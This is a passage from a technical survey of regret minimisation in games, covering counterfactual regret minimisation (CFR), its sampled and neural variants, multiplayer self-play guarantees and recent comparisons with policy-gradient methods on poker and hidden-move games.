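| Player 1: A | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0 | 2 |
| Player 1: C | −1 | 1 |

C is strictly dominated, because B earns 1 more whatever player 2 does. Suppose the referee recommends (A, a) half the time, (B, b) a quarter of the time, and (C, b) a quarter of the time. Player 1 earns 5/4 on average by following the recommendations and 1 by always playing B, the best fixed action. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though player 1 plays C a quarter of the time.

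Regret matching eventually stops choosing C. C's regret falls behind B's by 1 in every round, and B's total regret after T rounds is at most 3√(3T), since the payoff range is 3 and there are three actions. After 27 rounds, C's total regret must be negative, so the current policy gives C probability 0. Gibson proves that common regret-minimising methods also eliminate actions that become dominated once the players have stopped using other dominated actions.

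Gibson proves the result for CFR on game trees under certain conditions. In each round, the better action's lead is multiplied by η_-i(s), so it shrinks if the opponents rarely let play reach s. The result applies to any number of players, but avoiding dominated actions is a weak guarantee. In the coordination game, for example, neither action is dominated, so the result rules out neither.

The current policy eventually gives a dominated action probability 0, while the average policy still gives it a small probability from the early rounds. With more than two players, the average policy also isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. Gibson therefore proposed a version of CFR for such games that keeps only the current policy. In three-player limit hold'em, it produced a program as strong as the winner of the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition, using a quarter of the time and half the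 memory that standard CFR needed.

With three players, separate averages can fail for another reason. If players 2 and 3 have always chosen the same action as each other, player 1's best reply may depend on that match. Once players 2 and 3 follow their average policies independently, their actions no longer always match, and a policy that did well against them over the rounds may do badly.

In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) ask when policies from self-play, where an algorithm trains against copies of itself, still work against new opponents. They define a policy's vulnerability as its payoff against the other players' average policies minus its worst payoff against any opponents in a given set. In the coordination game, one training run might settle on both players choosing A and another on both choosing B. Both outcomes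 are equilibria, but players from different runs would earn 0 together.

MacQueen and Wright start from constant-sum polymatrix games. In such a game, each player plays a separate two-player game against each of several others, using the same action in all of them, and the payoffs of all the players add up to a constant. Because each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs against single opponents, correlation between the opponents' choices does not change its expected value. The average policies therefore again form an approximate equilibrium. If no player's average regret exceeds ε, no player can gain more than nε by switching policies, where n is the number of players.

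Even an equilibrium policy may not be safe. In a three-player example, players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or one another, and player 0 either relaxes or defends. A successful attack wins β from its victim. Defending always earns player 0 zero. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other, which cancels out, and player 0 relaxes. If player 1 alone switches to attacking player 0, it wins β from player 0 but loses β to player 2, so it gains nothing. But if players 1 and 2 both switch, player 0 loses 2β.

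The equilibrium is unsafe because it is not an equilibrium in every two-player game. In the game between players 0 and 1, player 1 would gain β by attacking. If no player can gain more than γ in any of the two-player games, a new opponent can reduce player i's payoff by at most γ in each game, so player i's vulnerability is at most γ times the number of opponents. In this example, that bound equals the loss of 2β.

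MacQueen and Wright call a game subgame stable if all its approximate equilibria are also approximate equilibria of the two-player games between pairs of its players. They prove that in games close to this type, self-play with any algorithm whose regret vanishes gives policies of bounded vulnerability. Their experiments on Leduc poker suggest that regret minimisation ends up in a part of the game that a game of this type approximates well. This may explain why self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer hold'em without a general guarantee.

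### Information states the player never reaches

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, a policy with zero exploitability can play badly at information states that its own moves avoid. In the Kuhn poker equilibrium with α = 1/3, player 1 bets every king at the start, so it never reaches Kpb, where it has passed with a king and player 2 has bet. The policy could always fold there and still be an equilibrium policy. But if player 1 passed a king by mistake and then faced a bet, folding would lose 1, while calling would win 2.

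Low exploitability guarantees little about a state that the player's own moves rarely reach. Changing the policy only at a state s raises the player's payoff by the player's own reach probability, η_i(s), times the improvement in counterfactual value at s. If the average policies have an exploitability of ε, that improvement is at most ε/η_i(s) against the opponent's average policy. If exploitability is 0.001 chips and the player's own moves reach s once in 1,000 hands, the bound is one chip.

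The average policy is particularly unreliable at such states because it weights each round by the same reach probability. Suppose player 1 bets every king from round 2 on. Only round 1, when the policy was uniform, then has positive weight at Kpb, so the average policy folds half its kings there forever. The current policy has called there since round 2, because counterfactual values leave out the player's own reach probability. The average policy's mistake loses at most 1/(4T) per hand after T rounds, because the average policy passes with a king less and less often, so exploitability can go to zero while the mistake remains.

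States reached only through an opponent's mistake are different, because a best response can make that mistake on purpose. Exploitability therefore limits how much the policy can lose through bad play there, but the policy can still give back what the opponent lost by making the mistake. If an opponent gives up one chip to reach a state, an equilibrium policy can play badly enough there to return that chip, since the opponent ends up no better off than without the mistake.

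A program can partly avoid both problems by giving every action a small minimum probability in every round. Every state then keeps a positive weight in the average, and every mistake has some effect on the payoffs. But the players must sometimes choose bad actions, so the policies converge to an equilibrium of a slightly different game.

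## Sampled and learned evaluation

Generalized policy iteration allows partial evaluation, so CFR can estimate counterfactual values from a sample of hands instead of walking through the whole game tree in every round.

The regret bound for regret matching holds for any sequence of values, including sampled estimates. If each estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true value on average, the errors partly cancel and their sum typically grows only with √T. The average regret therefore still goes to zero with high probability. But the bound is proportional to the range of the values given to regret matching, and sampling can make that range much larger than the payoff range.

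### Monte Carlo CFR

Marc Lanctot and three co-authors introduced Monte Carlo CFR in 2009. Its cheapest form, outcome sampling, plays one hand per round and updates only the information states along the way. Suppose that the program draws the hand z with probability p(z), and that player i takes action a at history h in that hand. The estimate of the counterfactual value of a is

η_-i(h) × η(ha, z) × u_i(z) / p(z)

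where η(ha, z) is the probability that the current policies continue from ha to z, and u_i(z) is the payoff. Actions that do not occur in the hand get an estimate of 0. Dividing by p(z) is importance weighting, which compensates for how rarely the program draws the hand. Averaging over all hands multiplies each estimate by p(z), so p(z) cancels and leaves the exact counterfactual value.

If chance and the opponent move with their actual probabilities, those probabilities cancel too, and only player i's own sampling probabilities remain in the denominator. In the first round of Kuhn poker, with uniform policies, player 1 passes a jack and then calls a bet in one hand out of 24. The payoff is −2 and the probability of player 1's two moves is 1/4, so the estimate for calling at Jpb is −8. In the other 23 hands it is 0. The estimates average −1/3, the exact value, but their standard deviation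 is 1.6.

In the second round player 1 bets every card, so hands drawn from the current policies never reach Jpb and the program has to explore. If it passes the jack with probability 1/20 and then folds or calls with equal probability, the estimate for folding is −1/(1/40) = −40 in one hand out of 120 and 0 in the rest. The true value is again −1/3, and a player can lose at most 2 in a hand.

External sampling avoids these weights. It draws one outcome for chance and one action for the opponent, but tries every action of the player it is updating. The walk then reaches h with probability η_-i(h), which is the weight in the counterfactual value, so the program only has to add up payoffs. In the first round of Kuhn poker, one walk in six on average reaches Jpb and adds −1 for folding and −2 for calling, which gives the correct averages of −1/6 and −1/3.

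This requires visiting more information states in every round, about the square root of the size of the game according to Liu and colleagues. For the board game Stratego, whose tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, that is more than 10²⁰⁰ information states, while a single playthrough visits at most 4,000.

### Baselines and more even deals

A baseline reduces the noise of outcome sampling. It is a guess b(h, a) at the value of an action. If the program samples the action with probability p and then observes a payoff u, it uses b + (u − b)/p as its estimate. If it samples another action, it uses b. The average is

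p × [b + (u − b)/p] + (1 − p) × b = u

so even a bad guess adds no bias. With a perfect guess the estimate is always exact. Martin Schmid and co-authors added baselines to Monte Carlo CFR in 2019 and learned them during the run.

Baselines remove only the noise that arises after play reaches a state. In the exploration example, folding at Jpb always loses 1, so −1 is a perfect baseline. The estimate for folding is then −20 in one hand out of 60, instead of −40 in one out of 120, and its standard deviation falls from 3.6 to 2.6. A baseline at Jpb cannot change the remaining factor of 20, which comes from player 1 rarely passing at J. Liu and colleagues also note that estimates with baselines still have a large range.

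Sampling chance events also adds noise, because independent draws can deal some hands too often for a while. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) spreads the draws more evenly. Each chance node stores a number between 0 and 1, which starts out random. Each visit adds about 0.618 to this number and keeps the fractional part, which selects the outcome. After N visits, the error in the outcome frequencies is of order log(N)/N, compared with 1/√N for independent draws.

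With external sampling, this change reduced final exploitability by 28% in Kuhn poker, 25% in Leduc hold'em and 4% in Goofspiel, a bidding game. It made no clear difference in liar's dice or in parts of larger hold'em games. The draws can become biased because past outcomes affect the policies, which affect how often play returns to a node. Li and colleagues prove the usual 1/√T guarantee only for a version that resets the sequences in every walk.

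### Networks instead of tables

Sampling reduces the time per round but still requires a table of all the information states. A neural network can replace the table and generalise from the states it has seen to similar ones. Four methods do this in different ways:

| Method | What the networks approximate | How the program samples |
|---|---|---|
| Deep CFR | cumulative regrets, average policy | external sampling |
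| DREAM | cumulative regrets, baselines | single hands with importance weights |
| ARMAC | q-values of past policies, rescaled cumulative regrets | single hands against past policies |
| ESCHER | values of histories, rescaled cumulative regrets, average policy | single hands with a fixed policy for the updating player |

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) introduced Deep CFR, which stores sampled regrets from all rounds and trains a network to predict them. The best prediction for an action at s is the average of its stored regrets, which is their total divided by the number of visits to s. This divisor is the same for every action at s, so it doesn't affect regret matching. The paper proves that Deep CFR converges to an approximate equilibrium. In poker, Deep CFR beat neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) and was competitive with tabular programs that group similar hands using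 expert knowledge.

DREAM, by Steinberger and colleagues, samples single hands with learned baselines instead of using external sampling. It therefore needs no model of the game, but it still uses importance weights.

ARMAC, which Audrūnas Gruslys and co-authors proposed in 2020, avoids the weights by replaying old policies. It stores the network from every round. During training, it picks a past round at random and has the opponent play that round's policy. A critic network estimates the q-values of the policies from that round. At each state s it visits, ARMAC records the advantage of every action, which is the action's q-value minus the value of the state.

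The opponent's old policies now do the weighting. A past round t contributes to the records at s in proportion to η_-i,t(s). The average record is therefore

R_T(s, a) / Σ_t η_-i,t(s)

Dividing every action's total regret by the same denominator again leaves the regret-matching policy unchanged. At Jpb in Kuhn poker, the total regrets after two rounds are 1/12 for folding and −5/12 for calling. η_-1 was 1/6 and then 1/3, so the denominator is 1/2. The average records are 1/6 and −5/6, twice the totals, so the policy is the same.

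ESCHER, by Stephen McAleer and co-authors, trains a critic on whole histories, including the hidden cards. The critic estimates the value of every action at a history, so the program doesn't have to try the actions or divide by the probability of sampling them. The player being updated explores with the same policy in every round, usually the uniform one. The probability of reaching s is then η_-i,t(s) times a factor that stays constant across rounds, and this factor drops out of regret matching. If the exploring policy changed between rounds, the factor would change too, and some rounds would count too much.

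The recorded advantages stay within the payoff range, but uniform exploration wastes most of the hands. A player who chooses uniformly among nine options at each move makes any particular sequence of four moves only once in 6,561 hands on average.

These methods also have to represent the average policy. A network can't keep a running total as a table does, and averaging its weights doesn't average its policies, so programs use one of two workarounds. Deep CFR trains a separate network to imitate the average policy, which introduces a second approximation error. DREAM stores a snapshot of the network from every round and picks one at random before each hand. This mixture is equivalent to the average policy, but a run of 1,000 rounds requires storing 1,000 networks, and computing the average probability of a single action requires evaluating all of them.

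### The actor-critic advantage as a regret

Many reinforcement learning programs already use advantages. An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, to make actions with positive advantages more likely, and a critic to estimate the values. Srinivasan and colleagues showed that in games with hidden information the advantage is a rescaled counterfactual regret:

q(s, a) − v(s) = r(s, a) / η_-i(s)

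This follows from dividing both counterfactual values by η_-i(s). In the first round of Kuhn poker, calling at Kpb has a regret of 1/4 and η_-1 is 1/6, so the advantage is 3/2. An ordinary actor-critic update therefore changes the policy in the direction of CFR's regrets for that round, using hands from the current policies and no importance weights. The critic can learn from the final payoffs of complete hands, which avoids the problem of passing values between information states.

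The paper derives regret bounds for two versions of the update. Both store a probability for every action at every state, take a gradient step of size 1/√k in round k, and then move to the nearest valid probabilities. In the first version, all the steps increase the payoff of the whole game. After K rounds, the stated bound on player i's overall regret is

(|S_i| / η_min) × [√K + (√K − 1/2) |A| Δ²]

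where η_min is the smallest reach probability that player i's own policy gives any state in any round. In the second version, each step increases the value of its own state, and the bound has no η_min:

|S_i| × [√K + (√K − 1/2) |A| Δ²]

The difference comes from the gradients. Making action a more likely at s changes the payoff of the whole game at a rate of η_i(s) × qᶜ(s, a), the trajectory q-value. At a state the player rarely reaches, the steps are tiny, so mistakes persist. The local guarantee bounds regrets that include the factor η_i(s), and converting them to counterfactual regrets means dividing by it, in the worst case by η_min. By contrast, the value of s changes at the rate q(s, a), which leaves out the player's own reach. Srinivasan and colleagues compare the first version to cautious forms of policy iteration and the second to taking a greedy step at every state.

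Both proofs take the weight on the regrets out of the sum as if it were constant, but it changes from round to round, so this step does not hold in general. Suppose an action's regret alternates between +1 in rounds with weight 1/2 and −1/2 in rounds with weight 1. The weighted sum stays near 0, while the actual total grows by 1/2 every two rounds. Liu and colleagues' later proof deals with this problem by requiring the weights to change slowly.

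Srinivasan and colleagues tested three update rules with networks on Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em:

- QPG increases each action's probability according to its advantage.
- RPG reduces the sum of the positive advantages. Its gradient at a state is QPG's multiplied by the number of actions with a positive advantage, so the two are identical when there are two actions.
- RMPG is QPG with the negative advantages set to zero.

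The best settings updated the critic 128 times for every policy update, so evaluation ran much longer than improvement. In two-player Leduc hold'em, NFSP improved faster at first, but the three new rules (QPG, RPG and RMPG) caught up, and all three converged much faster than A2C, a standard actor-critic method. RMPG then seemed to stall. This comparison used the new rules' current policies and NFSP's average policy. Against opponents produced by 500 rounds of CFR, QPG and RPG won more than A2C and eventually more than NFSP. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried a sampled CFR with a regret network, but could not make it stable.

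### ABCs: testing whether the environment changes

D'Amico-Wong and colleagues combined CFR with Boltzmann Q-learning, which follows one playthrough at a time and needs little computation but fails in poker. Their algorithm, ABCs, tests whether what follows each action at each information state has stayed the same during training.

1. Record the rewards and the true histories that follow the action, including hidden cards.
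2. Compare the first half of the records with the second half, using a chi-squared test.
3. If the test finds no change, use the Q-learning update, which relies on stored averages. Otherwise, add a correction so that the update reflects the current policies.

At every state the program follows one action drawn from its policy, plus every other action for which the test has found a change. It therefore follows a single path in a fixed environment, apart from false alarms, and behaves almost like external sampling in poker.

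Suppose player 1 passes a queen in Kuhn poker and player 2 bets. With uniform policies, player 2 is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. If player 2 starts bluffing less, the king becomes more likely. The test needs access to player 2's card to detect this change, so the method requires a simulator that reveals hidden information.

In a Markov decision process, ABCs converges to the optimal policy at most about A times more slowly than Q-learning, where A is the number of actions. In two-player zero-sum games, its average policy converges to an equilibrium. The proof of this assumes a test that never makes mistakes and separate value tables for the two kinds of update, and it gives no convergence rate. The experiments used one table and the real test, which ran only 5% of the time.

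D'Amico-Wong and colleagues tested ABCs with three random seeds on a laptop. It performed about as well as Q-learning on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and about as well as sampled CFR on Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and weighted rock-paper-scissors. They also built a game that combines a round of Cartpole with a hand of Leduc hold'em, and only ABCs solved both parts efficiently. Q-learning failed at the poker, a CFR variant similar to external sampling explored Cartpole more than necessary, and outcome sampling was too noisy for such a long game. All the tests were small, and the combined game suits ABCs especially well.

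### QFR: a penalty that playthroughs can estimate

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, QFR, avoids importance weights entirely by learning from trajectory q-values, which it can estimate directly from a playthrough. It also doesn't use the average policy. Its guarantee depends on a penalty that discourages extreme policies. The usual version weights the penalty at each state by the player's own reach probability, so estimating it from a playthrough would require dividing by the opponent's reach probability. Liu and colleagues avoid this division by weighting the penalty by the reach probability of all players and chance together, which is the probability that a playthrough reaches that state.

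With one playthrough per round, the policies' distances to the equilibrium of the penalised game provably add up to order √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithms, so at least one policy is within order 1/√T of that equilibrium. The equilibrium's exploitability in the original game is proportional to the strength of the penalty, so a program can lower it by reducing the penalty over time.

The experiments covered Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, liar's dice with four-sided dice and a tiny game of Hex with hidden moves, each with 100 random seeds. QFR beat the outcome-sampling versions of CFR and CFR+ in all four games. A competing method that also uses importance weights had slightly lower exploitability than QFR in liar's dice, 0.167 against 0.174. The program used the same step size at every state, although the theorem requires larger steps at later decisions.

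When every method could sweep the whole tree, QFR performed worse than the CFR version of PRM⁺, even though the comparison used current policies. QFR's advantage therefore comes from sampling. In a separate test with a neural network on Leduc hold'em, adding importance weights made the gradients keep growing, and the network did not converge.

### Policy gradients against CFR networks since 2025

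By 2025 most researchers believed that ordinary policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) tested this belief by comparing seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs. The five test games were a version of liar's dice and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see the opponent's moves. Each game has 6 million to 27 million information states, compared with 936 in Leduc hold'em, the usual benchmark.

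Three of the algorithms were general policy-gradient methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits the size of each policy change and adds a bonus for random play, and PPG is a variant of PPO. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) maximises the expected q-value minus separate penalties for moving away from the previous policy and from a fixed reference policy. All three take partial improvement steps, as in generalized policy iteration. The other algorithms were NFSP, PSRO (which builds a growing set of best responses), R-NaD (the method behind a strong Stratego program) and ESCHER, the only one based on CFR.

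For each game and algorithm, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three seeds, then reran the best five with ten new seeds. Every run lasted 10 million steps. The three general methods had the lowest exploitability and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases, PSRO rarely did, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. The paper suggests that ESCHER's uniform exploration covers too few of the relevant positions.

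The tuning also helps explain why earlier studies found PPO weak. The best bonuses for random play were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software are between 0 and 0.01.

The evidence against CFR-based networks is narrow despite the number of runs. The study includes only one such method, four of its five games are similar, and all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps in preliminary runs. Rudolph and colleagues expected the general methods to do better and did the tuning themselves, though they published every setting and result.

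The study is also not evidence against CFR with full sweeps. After 512 rounds, tabular discounted CFR had an exploitability (halved) of 0.0004 in hidden-move tic-tac-toe and 0.001 in the harder version of Hex. In a check of the MMD code, MMD reached about 0.14 and 0.20 in the same games after 10 million steps. The MMD figures come from learned opponents, which may miss some weaknesses. Tabular CFR did far more work, because it covered the entire game in every round.

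Newer CFR networks may do better than ESCHER. In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that most neural versions imitate plain CFR. An average of stored regrets cannot reproduce the truncated totals of CFR+. Their network learns each new total from its previous prediction plus the latest sampled advantages, with discounting and truncation. A value network reduces the noise. The method converged faster than other model-free neural methods in standard test games and played better against opponents in a large poker game.

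Work from 2026 mostly strengthens the case for policy gradients. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces VRPO, which had over 15% lower exploitability than PPO, PPG and MMD on games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc hold'em, using about 5% more computation. The paper compares VRPO only with other policy-gradient methods, not with CFR.

*Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) makes that comparison on a takeover auction with about 6,655 states. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007, lower than exact CFR reached within the budget shown, while PPO averaged 0.031 and varied widely between seeds. The policy-gradient scores also come from averages, taken over the last part of training.

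Deep CFR has trouble in still smaller games. In *BluffJAX* (2026), a software library for games with hidden information, the algorithm nearly converged on Kuhn poker within 100 iterations but struggled with Leduc hold'em.
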